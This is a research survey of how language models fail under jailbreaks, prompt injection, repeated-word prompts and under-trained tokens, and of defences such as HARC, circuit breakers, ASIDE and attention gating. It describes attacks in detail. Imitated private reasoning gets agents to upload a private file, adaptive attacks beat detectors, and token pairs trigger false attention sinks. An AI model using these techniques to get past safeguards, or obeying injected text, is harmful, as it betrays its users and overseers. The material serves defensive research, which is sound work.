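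The detector needs only ordinary harmful and harmless prompts, not examples of jailbreaks. Against the attack that had beaten JBShield, it scored an AUROC of 0.99, meaning there is a 99% chance that it ranks a random attack as more suspicious than a random ordinary prompt. Derya and Sunar then attacked the new detector with full knowledge of how it works. Their best attack succeeded 7% of the time and took 13 times as much computation.

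They attribute this to a conflict between the attacker's aims. The attacker has to weaken the refusal signal to get an answer, but keep the pattern of refusal readings normal to avoid detection. This is a good example of a diagnosis guiding a defence, because the detector checks for the fault that lets the attack work. However, the experiments cover only attacks that append an optimised string of characters. A request disguised as code might never produce a refusal signal. Its readings could then look like those of a harmless prompt, and the attacker would not face this conflict.

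### Training the model to act on harm

Detectors leave the model's own behaviour unchanged. Latent adversarial training, proposed in 2024, changes it by disturbing the activations during training and teaching the model to behave safely anyway. Refusal-feature adversarial training is a more specific version that removes the refusal direction while the model processes harmful requests and trains it to refuse them regardless. This should help if harm is an unused concept, because the model has to base its refusal on some other signal, such as its representation of harm. It should help less where that representation is missing too. Adversarial training also often makes the model refuse more harmless requests.

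Circuit breakers, also from 2024, target harmful content directly by training the model's activations for harmful requests away from their usual pattern, so that the model cannot continue with a harmful answer. Like the other methods, this relies on the activations already distinguishing harmful content from harmless content.

Chua and colleagues compared circuit breakers with HARC, their own method, which tries to tie the detection of harm to refusal. HARC trains a small set of additional weights with a penalty on each harmful request:

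penalty = max(0, m − p_harm) + max(0, m − p_refusal).

Here p_harm is the cosine similarity between the activations at the end of the request and the harmfulness direction, p_refusal is the same measure for the refusal direction at the end of the prompt, and m is a target. If m is 0.5, p_harm is 0.6 and p_refusal is 0.1, the penalty is 0.4, and training raises only p_refusal. On harmless requests, the penalty applies to any positive value. The method adds similar penalties during the answer. It also trains the model on examples of refusals and keeps its answers to harmless requests close to the original model's.

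The researchers tested each method with four jailbreaks: PAIR, CodeAttack, DeepInception and a set of persuasion prompts. They also measured how often the models refused harmless requests that sound dangerous.

| Method | Llama: average attack success | Llama: CodeAttack success | Llama: harmless requests refused | Qwen: average attack success | Qwen: CodeAttack success | Qwen: harmless requests refused |
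|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added defence | 43.0% | 35.0% | 10.9% | 63.2% | 41.7% | 9.1% |
| Training on examples of refusal | 15.7% | 45.5% | 23.9% | 25.7% | 50.5% | 33.9% |
| Training on preferred answers | 6.7% | 15.7% | 48.8% | 32.4% | 39.7% | 16.5% |
| Circuit breakers | 12.0% | 27.7% | 11.3% | 50.9% | 39.2% | 5.7% |
| Refusal direction added at run time | 35.5% | 34.3% | 28.3% | 58.9% | 40.2% | 12.6% |
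| HARC | 9.2% | 29.0% | 3.5% | 13.3% | 34.0% | 2.6% |

In some respects, HARC's results closely match the diagnosis. On Llama, the attack success rate fell from 65.5% to 1.0% for persuasion and from 47.0% to 6.0% for PAIR, but only from 35.0% to 29.0% for CodeAttack. The activations followed the same pattern, with DAN and PAIR prompts moving after training to where openly harmful requests lie, while CodeAttack prompts stayed with the harmless ones. Chua and colleagues explain that their method strengthens an existing harm signal and can do little when that signal is nearly zero.

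Other results fit less well. DeepInception prompts looked safe at every layer in *JailbreakScope*, yet HARC reduced the attack's success rate on Llama from 24.5% to 1.0%. The harm may become detectable once the model starts to answer, or the newer model may represent these prompts differently. Training on refusal examples alone, using the same data but no harm or refusal directions, reduced the success rate of persuasion to 3.7% and PAIR to 4.7% on Llama. HARC's clearest advantage over this simpler training is that the model refuses far fewer harmless requests.

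The penalty also connects the two concepts less than the name HARC (Harmfulness-And-Refusal Coupling) suggests. It raises both readings on harmful examples but does not require refusal to follow from harm. The directions became more closely aligned after training, but that could also happen if the model learned to refuse those examples for other reasons. Applying the penalties only to the prompt or only to the answer reduced attacks about as much as applying them to both, so the comparison does not show that robustness requires the readings during the answer.

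Adding the refusal direction at run time, when a prompt meets some condition, had little effect on either model. In principle, this is the most direct way to fix an unused concept. The method may work poorly because of how it decides when to act, but the comparison does not test this separately.

Combining HARC with training on preferred answers reduced CodeAttack's success rate to 6.0% on Llama and 19.0% on Qwen. The average over all four attacks fell to 1.5% on Llama but rose to 26.0% on Qwen, twice the rate with HARC alone. On the much larger Llama-3.1-70B, HARC alone reduced CodeAttack's success rate from 68.8% to 24.2%, which would make sense if a larger model detects more of the harm in code.

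Circuit breakers still compare well on Llama, where they cut successful attacks by nearly three-quarters while hardly increasing refusals of harmless requests, but they did much less on Qwen. Derya and Sunar also cite adaptive attacks that succeeded every time against both released circuit-breaker models. Chua and colleagues tested HARC only against existing jailbreaks, not adaptive attacks. Someone who can retrain the model can also undo HARC's protection. The same comparison leaves out latent and refusal-feature adversarial training, so it does not show whether training against a missing refusal signal works better than strengthening the signal.

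### Choosing a defence from behaviour alone

In *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, Helm, Liu and Yang (2026) chose defences without examining what any model represents. They sent the same prompts to 82 models from 24 providers, turned each answer into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, and measured how far apart the models were on average. Models that give similar answers should then benefit from the same defence.

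The defence was a single example of a harmful request and a refusal, placed before every prompt. For each of 23 models, the researchers tested 220 such examples and kept the one that worked best. They then gave other models the example chosen for their nearest neighbour among the 23. For 30 of these models, they could also test an example chosen for a model from the same provider. The neighbour's example reduced attack success by 32.7 percentage points and the same-provider example by 28.6 when refusals were identified from a list of phrases. When a language model judged the responses instead, the reductions were 22.1 and 21.2 points. Choosing from the examples of three representative models gave nearly all the benefit of choosing from all 23.

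Behaviour also predicted which models were vulnerable. With 50 prompts instead of the full 2,622, a method that combined the distances with the models' own results identified the most vulnerable quarter with an average precision of 0.94, where 1 is perfect. Distances based on harmless prompts predicted vulnerability about as well as those based on a typical category of harmful prompts. The method may therefore measure a general readiness to comply. That would help in choosing what to test, but it would not distinguish a model that misses harm from one that detects it and complies.

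The defence was similarly imprecise. In the models for which the researchers had chosen the examples, the share of harmless prompts answered fell from 73% to 41% as measured by the list of phrases, and from 68% to 47% as judged by the language model. Helm and colleagues found that this loss roughly cancelled the reduction in successful attacks. They attribute it to the use of refusal examples, not to how they matched models, because examples from a neighbour, the same provider or a random model increased harmless refusals by similar amounts. HARC reduced attacks with no such loss on one of its two tests of harmless requests and almost none on the other. However, it needs access to a model's weights, whereas Helm's method needs only the model's answers.

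## Prompt injection: a model that judges who is speaking by style

Jailbreaks raised the question of whether a model represents harm, and prompt injection raises the question of whether it represents who wrote each part of its input. "Cancel tomorrow's meeting" is an order if it comes from the user, but only information if it appears in an email the model was asked to summarise.

### Role tags and the authority they carry

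A chat model receives its whole input as one sequence of tokens. Special tokens called role tags divide the sequence into parts, and each role carries a different authority:

- System text holds the developer's standing instructions, which outrank everything else.
- User text holds requests, which the model should carry out within those instructions.
- Tool text holds web pages, files and the output of programs. The model should use it as information but never obey it.
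- Reasoning text is the model's own working, which it trusts and acts on.
- Assistant text is what the model has said to the user.

The software around the model adds these tags, so someone who writes a web page cannot change them. A prompt injection is text that gains more authority than its tag allows. Typically, an attacker hides a command in a web page, and an agent (a model that uses tools to carry out tasks) reads the page and obeys the command as if its user had given it.

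*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes two ways a model might resist a command injected through a tool. It could register that the command came from a tool and ignore it however it is worded, or it could recognise the wording of a familiar attack. Only the first would protect it against new attacks. Earlier studies had found that moving an instruction from one role to another often leaves a model's output unchanged. But behaviour alone cannot show whether the model misjudged the source or judged it correctly and ignored it. The source would be a misrepresented concept in the first case and an unused one in the second.

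### Imitated reasoning

Ye and colleagues designed an attack that should work only if the target model is wrong about where a text came from. A second language model writes a passage that imitates the target's private reasoning and concludes that a forbidden request is allowed. The attacker then places the passage in a user message or a web page.

The attack was tested on six OpenAI models with 313 harmful requests. The bare requests and standard jailbreaks succeeded 0 to 4% of the time. Imitated reasoning succeeded more than 80% of the time on o4-mini and the two open gpt-oss models, and 17 to 52% of the time on the GPT-5 family. In a second test, a web page told an agent to upload a private file. Most of the models uploaded it in 0 to 2% of trials when given a plain command, but all of them uploaded it in 56 to 70% of trials when given imitated reasoning.

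The quality of the argument hardly mattered. Passages that gave an absurd reason for the request, such as the colour of the user's shirt, succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 63% for plausible ones. Changing only the style, by rewriting the passages in ordinary prose, cut success from 61% to 10%. Smaller edits had less effect. On gpt-oss-20b, replacing the most characteristic phrase reduced success to 42%, and smoothing out the clipped syntax reduced it to 26%.

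If a model represented the passage as coming from outside, changing the style of an absurd argument probably wouldn't change whether the model accepted it. Ye and colleagues expect further training to teach models to spot this particular attack, but do not think it would correct the underlying mistake.

### Probes that can learn only the tag

The researchers needed a probe for roles to look for the mistake in the activations. In real conversations, text tagged as reasoning also sounds like reasoning, so a probe trained on conversations could learn either the tag or the style. To avoid this, they wrapped each of 250 passages of ordinary web text in all five tags, one at a time. The words are identical in every version, so a linear probe can tell the versions apart only by how the tag changes the activations of the words inside it.

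For each token, the probe gives a probability for every role. Ye and colleagues call the probability of the user role "Userness" and name the others in the same way. We call these probabilities the user reading, the reasoning reading and so on.

The first test used a conversation with gpt-oss-20b about growing tomatoes. On the model's reasoning passages, the probe's average reading for "reasoning" was 85% with the correct tags, 83% with all tags removed, and 85% with the whole conversation tagged as user text. In that last case, the reading for "user" on the same passages was only 2%. The probe could not have learned about style in training, so the style of the text must shift the activations in much the same direction as the tag does.

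The researchers then took user messages from 200 conversations and tagged them as tool output, which is the situation in a typical injection.

| Model | User reading, tagged as user | User reading, tagged as tool | Tool reading, tagged as tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

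If the tag decided the matter, the user reading would fall to nearly zero. Instead it fell by 3 to 12 percentage points.

For system text, the misleading cue is position. In gpt-oss-20b, untagged text at the very start of the input had a system reading close to 100%, while a correctly tagged system prompt placed 100 tokens later had a reading of about 5%. This may help explain why models often fail to prioritize system instructions over user instructions. When the two conflicted, the ratio of the system and user readings predicted which one gpt-oss-20b would follow with an AUROC of 0.74, versus 0.59 for a prediction based on token count.

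### Readings that predict which attacks succeed

If the failures happen because the model misjudges the source of a text, attacks should succeed more often when the misjudgment is larger. Ye and colleagues tested this on gpt-oss-20b in two experiments.

The first used 626 attempts: the 313 passages of imitated reasoning and a plain rewrite of each. The imitations had an average reasoning reading of 79%, compared with 68% for the model's real reasoning and 29% for the rewrites. When the researchers grouped the attempts by reading, the success rate rose from 9% in the lowest group to 90% in the highest.

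The second experiment used 1,000 trials of ordinary injection against an agent summarising a web page. The hidden command to upload a private file was always the same, but the researchers placed it in 212 different surroundings, some of which included a statement that it came from the user, a tool or the assistant. They measured the user reading only on the words of the command. The attack succeeded in 2% of trials in the group with the lowest user readings and 70% in the group with the highest.

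The user reading predicts success even when the stated source is held fixed. The researchers checked this with a logistic regression that included the stated source, because surroundings that name the user might simply be more persuasive. The coefficient for the user reading was still 6.01, so a reading ten points higher multiplies the odds of success by about e^0.601, or 1.8.

### Style as a stand-in for source

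These results fit well with the idea that the network misrepresents who is speaking. In ordinary conversations, user messages and tool outputs each have a typical style, so judging the source by style gives the right answer. In an injection, the style doesn't match the source. The network represents the text as coming from the source its style suggests, and tends to behave accordingly. The evidence is more complete here than for KataGo's rings, where nobody has measured the liberty count that the network supposedly gets wrong.

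Ye and colleagues did not show that the model obeys an injected command because it represents the command as coming from the user. They changed the text, not the activations, and a change of style might move the probe's reading while affecting the model's behaviour by some other route. A direct test would keep the command's text the same, edit the activations to lower its user reading, and see whether the agent still obeys. Researchers have done this kind of experiment with the directions for harmfulness and refusal.

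The probes also do not rule out that the model records the true tag in a second direction, one that style does not affect. They were trained on neutral text, so they find the directions in which a tag moves the activations of neutral text. A probe trained on text whose style and tag disagree could detect such a direction. If it did, the model would have an accurate concept of the source that it does not use, alongside the misrepresented one.

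The study probed only four open models, with roughly 20 to 120 billion parameters. Imitated reasoning also worked on larger closed models, but outsiders cannot probe those. Ye and colleagues did not test a defence, though they suggest using their probes to judge whether a defence has changed how a model represents roles.

### Recognising an injection and obeying it

Other researchers have looked for injections in activations without asking about roles. Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, compared five such signals on two open models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B-it:

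- Attention Tracker measures how far certain attention heads have turned from the user's task to the external text. If they give 0.2 of their attention to the task and 0.6 to the external text, the score is 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75.
- The role probe follows Ye's method, but measures how much the external text reads as system text instead of user text.
- The exposure probe, designed by Dong and colleagues, detects whether an agent's latest tool result contained an injection.
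- PIShield is a probe on the last token of the prompt, trained to tell injected prompts from clean ones.
- J-lens translates activations into words, and a classifier then looks for words related to attacks.

Each model received 2,000 attacks. Language-model judges found that Qwen followed the injected command 800 times and Gemma 569 times. The table gives the AUROC for telling each group of attacks from the same 1,000 harmless prompts, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

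| Signal | Qwen: successful attacks | Qwen: failed attacks | Gemma: successful attacks | Gemma: failed attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention Tracker | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
| Role probe | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
| Exposure probe | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.855 | 0.615 |
| PIShield | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |
| J-lens | 0.753 | 0.850 | 0.519 | 0.788 |

PIShield and J-lens check for signs of an injection, and they work best on attacks that fail. Gupta and Tembey suggest that a blatant injection is easy for the model to detect and therefore easy to refuse. Attention and role readings work better on attacks that succeed, probably because they measure something closer to what makes the model follow the injection.

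The role result supports Ye's account on two more models, but only indirectly. The successful and failed attacks also differ in wording and length. Some of the successful attacks had failed until the researchers added a line claiming authority for the command, and that line might raise the system reading by itself. These attacks make up 234 of Gemma's 569 successes but only 53 of Qwen's 800. The role probe's advantage on successful attacks is larger for Qwen, so the added line is unlikely to explain most of that advantage in Qwen.

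Attention was the stronger signal on both models, which might mean the role reading is only part of the mechanism. The difference might also come from the change from user to system readings, since a hidden command usually imitates a user.

A model can also recognise an injection and act on it anyway. Gupta and Tembey cite a 2026 study in which Dong and colleagues examined 634 turns where Qwen3-8B encountered an injection that the exposure probe detected. In 47.0% of them, the model explicitly acknowledged the risk but still took an action that did not defend against it. In another 30.9%, it did not discuss the risk at all.

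This looks like an unused concept, but it need not contradict Ye's diagnosis, because whether a text contains an attack and who wrote it are separate concepts. A model could register that a command is suspicious, fail to act on that, and also represent the command as coming from its user. Dong's figures do not show how often this happens, because they do not include role readings.

### What an injection probe may have learned instead

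A probe for injections can score well even if the model has not registered a malicious meaning. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), whose work Gupta and Tembey summarise, examined a probe for injections against agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen. They found that the length of the input, or the position or visual appearance of the text, could explain the probe's high score. Fomin (2026) found that probes can also learn which dataset an example came from. If all the attacks come from one collection and all the harmless prompts from another, such a probe scores well on those collections but not on new ones.

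Ye's probes are less exposed to this problem because every passage appears under every tag. The researchers also added filler text for some models so that position would not reveal the role. Gupta and Tembey put attacks and harmless prompts in the same layout, which removes one shortcut, but the contents still differ in length, subject and wording.

Models trained to resist prompt injection can learn shortcuts too. SecAlign, a leading defence, fine-tunes a model to prefer answers that follow the user's instruction over answers that follow an instruction in the data. *Heads of Security* (Shilov, Yang et al., 2026) tested Llama-3.3-70B with and without this training on multiple-choice questions preceded by five worked examples. The SecAlign version scored 16.1%, compared with 56.3% for the original, and often answered one of the examples instead of the final question. In conversations, it sometimes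 treated the user's later instructions as data for an earlier one. It seems to have learned something closer to "follow the first instruction" than "follow the user".

### Marking the source in the embeddings

If a model judges source by cues that an attacker can imitate, the natural remedy is to give it a cue that is impossible to fake. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) offers a proof that no defence can be perfect while instructions and data share the same representations and nothing enforces a separation between them. The proof covers only perfect prevention, not how rare successful attacks can become.

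A language model first turns each token into a list of numbers, its embedding. The same word normally gets the same embedding whether it comes from the user or a web page, so the network has to work out the source from context. *Instructional Segment Embedding* (2024) proposed adding a second learned vector that depends only on the source:

x = E_token + E_source.

The application supplies the source, so an attacker's text cannot change it. *Context-Aware Hierarchical Learning* (2025) extends this with another set of learned vectors that let the adjustment vary from token to token.

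*ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) rotates the embeddings of data instead. It takes the numbers in pairs and turns each pair by 90 degrees, so that (x₁, x₂) becomes (−x₂, x₁). For example, an embedding of (0.6, 0.8) becomes (−0.8, 0.6), which has the same length but is at right angles to the original. The researchers then fine-tune the model on ordinary instructions, without any examples of attacks.

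They compared ASIDE with a standard model, which had markers around the data and a prompt explaining them, and with segment embeddings. Averaged over six models, ASIDE reduced the success rate of injections hidden in text from 14.7% to 4.9%, and of those hidden in code from 15.3% to 8.8%. On a third benchmark, the success rate fell from 45.6% to 28.1%, but the benefit varied widely between models. The rate fell from 47.0% to 8.1% for Qwen3 8B, but only from 44.3% to 43.7% for Llama 2 7B. Segment embeddings were hardly better than the standard model on average.

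Zverev and colleagues found a possible explanation by training linear probes to tell instruction tokens from data tokens in Llama 3.1 8B, using prompts designed to rule out simple shortcuts. At the input, the probes classified every token correctly with both ASIDE and segment embeddings. Through the later layers, probe accuracy stayed highest with ASIDE but fell to about the standard model's level with segment embeddings. A label at the input therefore seems to help only if later layers preserve it.

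The standard model's activations also separated instructions from data reliably, but only after several layers. This is some evidence that a model can represent the source of text correctly even if its behaviour follows style, although these probing experiments did not include text that imitates another role.

Zverev and colleagues also ran an intervention in which they gave the injected words in an ASIDE model the embeddings of instructions instead of data and left the rest of the input unchanged. The model then carried out the injected instruction almost twice as often. The label therefore affects behaviour, which is the kind of evidence that Ye's study lacks. However, the main experiments used existing collections of attacks rather than attacks developed against ASIDE.

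When Shilov and colleagues later applied ASIDE to GPT-OSS-20B, the model largely lost its ability to use tools, even though they tried several ways of adapting the method. It completed about 10% of tasks on one agent benchmark and almost none on three others. Shilov and colleagues also report that ASIDE resists adaptive attacks less well than their own defence.

### Marking the source in the attention

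Two defences from 2026 use the source to control how much attention one token pays to another. Zhang, Huang and Gu (2026), in *Origin Is All You Need*, combine a source embedding with a number added to each attention score before the scores become weights:

score = q·k / √d + B(source of the reading token, source of the token read).

Here q·k / √d is the usual attention score. When a token from the model or the user attends to an untrusted token, B is strongly negative, which makes the untrusted token's attention weight very small.

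On three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, this reduced the success rate of unfamiliar injections to 0.03% or less. When the researchers attacked their defended Llama-3-8B with full access to its weights, one attack succeeded 1.4% of the time, down from 50.7% without a defence, and another less than 2% of the time, down from about 48%. The new components mattered mainly against the second attack, since fine-tuning on the same data without them reduced the first attack's success rate to 3.2% but the second's only to 19.7%.

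When Zhang and colleagues set B to zero and kept the source embeddings, the defence failed. On Llama-3-8B, attacks succeeded 68 to 90% of the time, far more often than against the original model. The network evidently had not learned to use the embeddings. This does not rule out embeddings as a defence, because training with B in place put little pressure on the network to use them.

The low attack rates also depend on how the researchers labelled the text. In their training data and the matching test set, they label only the injected command as untrusted and the document around it as trusted. A real application has no way to identify which sentence is the attack, so it would have to label the whole web page as untrusted. The model could then barely use the page, because the method suppresses untrusted text instead of helping the model identify who is speaking. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge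 that it suppresses legitimate content with that label just as strongly.

Heads of Security, Shilov and colleagues' defence, is more selective. It gives each attention head its own gates, numbers between 0 and 1 that multiply the weight the head gives to text from each source. Suppose a head would give equal weight to the user's request and an injected command. If its gate is 1 for trusted text and 0.1 for untrusted text, the request gets 1 / (1 + 0.1), or 91%, of the attention the two share. Through training, heads that help the model follow instructions can stop attending to a web page while other heads still attend to it. Training changes only the gates, and Llama-3.3-70B has 46,080 of them.

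Learning a separate gate for each head in GPT-OSS-20B, instead of using one fixed gate for all heads, cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 11.1% to 1.1%. The agent completed almost as many of its tasks under attack, 59.6% compared with 60.8%. The gates reduced task completion more on another benchmark, where Llama-3.3-70B completed 18.3% of tasks with the gates and no attack, compared with 33.7% without them.

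For an adaptive test, Shilov and colleagues trained a language model by trial and error to rewrite injections until they worked. The best attacker succeeded 97% of the time against GPT-OSS-20B, 85% against the same model with SecAlign and 10% with the gates. On Llama-3.3-70B, the figures were 99%, 82% and 1%. The low rates with the gates are partly due to the attacker's training method, which builds on successful attacks. An attacker trained directly against the gates succeeded so rarely that it ended up weaker than one trained against SecAlign.

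An attack that uses the model's weights avoids that difficulty. The researchers had GPT-5.6-Sol refine one over 50 rounds against the gates on GPT-OSS-20B. The refined attack eventually succeeded on half of the test cases, but it needed about three times as much computation as it did against the undefended model or SecAlign. The two defences' results are not directly comparable, because this attack tailored its text to each case, while Zhang's attacks searched for one string that would work on many.

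### Role probes on a defended model

Of these defences, only Heads of Security has been examined with Ye's role probes. Shilov and colleagues trained the probes on GPT-OSS-20B with and without the gates. As Ye's diagnosis predicts for an effective defence, the gates made tool output much easier to identify as such across the layers and lowered the probes' "user" scores for injected commands.

The improved probe readings are weaker confirmation than they first appear. In the defended model, tool text passes through different gates from user text, and the probes were trained with those gates in place. The probes may be reading the effect of the gates directly, which no change of style can imitate. The readings show that the activations now contain information about the source that is harder to forge, but not that this information is why the model resists attacks, since the gates also reduce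 how much of the command reaches the heads that act on instructions.

In a further experiment, GPT-OSS-20B had to summarise emails and report any injected instructions, which tested whether it recognised the instructions as well as whether it obeyed them. The gates reduced the share it obeyed from 0.86% to 0.37%, but also reduced the share it reported from 11.0% to 3.1%. When the researchers kept only the gates that increase attention to untrusted text, the model reported 28.2% and obeyed 0.32%. A defence can thus make a model obey fewer injections but also warn its user less often, though a different choice of gates might avoid that trade-off.

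Even if every piece of text were correctly labeled with its source, the label would not determine whether the model should follow instructions in the text. For example, a user who asks an agent to install a program may want it to follow the instructions on the program's web page. Shilov and colleagues therefore intend their method for content that the model should only read, and they leave the application to specify which content that is.

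## Repeated words and under-trained tokens: narrow faults with narrow repairs

Authorship is a difficult concept for a network, which doesn't store it in any single place. Two other faults in language models involve the much simpler concepts of whether a token comes first in the input and what text a token stands for. Researchers have proposed a mechanism for each fault and a repair that targets it.

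### A word repeated until the model drifts

A language model reads text as tokens, which a program called a tokenizer picks from a fixed vocabulary. A common word is usually one token, while a rare word is split into several. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) showed that ChatGPT, when asked to repeat a single word, can drift into unrelated text, including passages memorised from its training data. A related OpenAI model was almost certain to drift after repeating a one-token word a few hundred times. With words of two or three tokens, the probability of another correct repeat was still above 99% after several thousand repeats.

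Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, trace the fault to the attention sink, the large share of attention that many heads give to the first token. A head's attention weights must add up to 1, so the head has to put its attention somewhere even when no token is useful to it. The sink matters for fluency. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) recounts an earlier finding that a model predicts text far worse once the first few tokens drop out of its memory, and recovers if four of them are kept.

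### How the network marks the first token

To create a sink, the network has to tell which token is first. An attention head's output at position i is, before a final linear step,

y_i = Σ α_ij v_j, summed over every position j up to i.

Here v_j is a vector the head computes from token j, and the weights α_ij add up to 1. In LLaMA-2, heads in the first layer tend to attend to tokens other than the current one. The first token has no earlier tokens, so its output is its own vector. Yona and colleagues found that this difference is clear enough for a single neuron to distinguish first tokens from later ones. One or two "sink neurons" in an early layer then add very large numbers to the first token's activations, and heads in later layers attend to it.

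In a long run of one word, every v_j is the same vector v, so the output is v whatever the weights are, just as it would be for a first token. The words before the run also affect the output, but their effect shrinks as the word repeats. If a head spread its attention evenly, a five-token instruction would get a third of it after ten repeats and 1% after 495. Yona and colleagues prove that the last repeated token's representation approaches that of the same token on its own as the run grows.

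The network thus misrepresents the concept of being the first token. Its rule is closer to "no other token's vector has been mixed in", which matches the true concept on ordinary text but fails on repetition. This rule would also explain why longer words are safer, since their tokens usually contribute different vectors.

### Testing the mechanism

Yona and colleagues found sink neurons in four models. A false sink appeared after about 450 repeats in LLaMA-1, 1,000 in LLaMA-2, 1,200 in Mistral and 4,000 in LLaMA-3. Setting the neurons to zero shrank the large activations on both the first token and the repeated ones, so the first-token sink and the false sinks share a mechanism.

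Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues (2026) tested the first step more directly in *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks*. They forced the sixteenth token of ordinary text to attend only to itself, then measured the share of heads that gave this token more than 30% of their attention on average. That share rose from 0.7% to 84% in Llama-2-7B and from zero to 51% in Qwen2-7B, but only from 3.7% to 15% in Mistral. Changing the position information attached to the first token made little difference.

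Kiya and colleagues also inserted a different token near the start of a run of one repeated token. In three of five models, the large activations appeared before the inserted token and subsided after it, as expected from the mechanism. In Mistral and Pythia, the effect was weaker and depended on which tokens were used. *Attention Needs to Focus* (2026) likewise found that every position in a repeated run behaves like a sink in Qwen3-4B and BLOOM.

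The diagnosis also predicted new failing inputs. In LLaMA-2, different first-layer heads handle different groups of tokens, so two tokens from the same group should trigger the fault without repetition. Yona and colleagues tried "Sch Com" and "elements description", and both tokens in each pair got far larger activations than normal tokens do. A filter that looks for repeated words would miss such inputs. The team did not measure how often this "cluster attack" makes a model leak training data.

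Other parts of the explanation are incomplete. Repeating "Another", "bit" or "dust" does not create a sink in LLaMA-2, and the team found that model's first-layer behaviour in no other model. Nobody has shown how a false sink leads to memorised text. Researchers also disagree about how large activations and sinks are linked. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) treats the sink as a consequence of the large activations, but *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a design that shrank the activations and left the sink in place.

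Language models also often miscount a short list of repeated words, but this is a different kind of failure. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) reports that a model can hold the correct count internally and still give the wrong answer, and that replacing spaces with commas sometimes corrects the answer. Because the model represents the count but does not use it, repairing the sink should not help.

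### A patch for the sink neuron

Yona and colleagues' repair for LLaMA-2 changes one neuron. As the model reads a prompt, the patch copies the neuron's value at the second token to every later position, and keeps that value as the model generates text. The patch leaves the first token alone, so the real sink remains. This is sensible because *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* found that removing the sink completely makes a model worse.

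Yona and colleagues show examples in which the patch stops the drift, but give no success rate. They measured its side effects on five standard benchmarks. LLaMA-2's scores changed by between −0.2 and +1.0 points. LLaMA-1 lost 1.8 points on one benchmark and barely changed on the others. Mistral lost between 0.5 and 1.1 points on each of the five. They call these changes negligible, though Mistral's consistent losses suggest that the patch slightly harms its performance.

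They report no attack designed to defeat the patch, and later studies of the mechanism have not tested it. The second token is an obvious target, because if an attacker found a token that activates the neuron in that position, the patch would copy the large value across the whole prompt.

A more thorough repair is to train models that do not need a sink. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* multiplies each head's output by a gate that depends on the input, so a head with nothing to contribute can output almost nothing. This greatly reduced attention to the first token. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) found that gates reduce the sink only if they respond to the current activations. If Yona's diagnosis is right, gated models should be much harder to disrupt with repeated words, but neither paper reports testing this.

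### Tokens that training hardly touched

The second fault, under-trained tokens, arises because developers usually build the tokenizer before they train the language model, and often from different data. They build it by repeatedly merging frequent pairs of neighbouring pieces of text. Some of the resulting tokens hardly ever appear in the model's training text. A famous example is " SolidGoldMagikarp". A model asked to repeat such a token may produce something unrelated.

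The cause is the token's embedding vector. Training adjusts this vector mainly when the token appears, so a token that never appears keeps a vector with almost no learned meaning, and the network has no concept of what text the token stands for.

Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, used this to find suspect tokens from the weights alone. Many training methods steadily shrink weights that are not in use, so an unusually short input vector is a warning sign. Some models share one set of vectors between input and output, and for these the researchers measured

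distance = 1 − (E_i · u) / (|E_i| |u|),

where E_i is the token's vector and u is the average vector of tokens known to be unused. A small distance means the token points in the same direction as the unused ones.

The researchers then prompted each model to repeat the most suspicious 2% of its tokens, and confirmed a token as faulty if the model gave it a probability below 1% in every prompt. Confirmed tokens typically made up 0.1 to 1% of the vocabulary. There were 20 in Llama-2-7B, 556 in Llama-3-8B and 3,161 in Gemma 2B. For OLMo, whose training data is public, the warning signs closely tracked how often each token had occurred in training. Checking the top 2% found 175 faulty tokens, compared with 191 for the whole vocabulary.

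GPT-NeoX and OLMo use the same tokenizer. GPT-NeoX trained on the data used to build it and had 10 confirmed under-trained tokens, while OLMo trained on other data and had 178. Land and Bartolo also used the diagnosis to predict failures in models whose weights they could not see. They took faulty tokens from open models that share a tokenizer with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and every OpenAI model older than GPT-4o mishandled many of them.

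They mostly proposed preventive repairs, such as building the tokenizer from data that resembles the model's training data, processing text the same way at every stage, and checking for under-trained tokens after a small trial run. Later work supports this approach. *From Where Words Come* (2026) found that 44% of the under-trained tokens in the coding model StarCoder2 came from variable names and their parts, and argues for limiting the influence of large code repositories on the tokenizer. *MUTANT* (2025) reports far fewer under-trained tokens when the last 10% of the vocabulary can include multi-word phrases.

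### More faulty tokens than the diagnosis covers

Searching for short vectors misses some faulty tokens. *GlitchMiner* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) instead searches for tokens that make the model most uncertain about what to write next. Among the first 2,000 tokens tested in each of ten models, it found an average of 980 that failed three different repetition prompts, while Land and Bartolo's method found 886. On Llama-2-7B-chat, GlitchMiner found 532 and Land and Bartolo's method found 186, though the latter did slightly better on Qwen2.5-7B.

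In *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel*, Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) broadened the search further with GlitchQuiz, which tests whether a model can repeat each token, spell it and count its characters. By this standard, 11.9% of the vocabulary of Qwen3.8-27B, a 2026 model, is faulty, and 6.8% fails the repetition test alone. Under-training probably explains only part of this. A model can learn what a common word means without learning its letters, because ordinary text seldom spells words out.

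### Four repairs on the same tests

Most repairs for existing models change something inside the network. *GlitchProber* (2024) adjusts abnormal activations. GlitchEdit, from *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel*, mixes a faulty token's embedding with those of normal neighbours. *GlitchCleaner* (Fan, Li and Li, 2026) adds small trained branches to later layers and switches these branches on only when a listed token appears.

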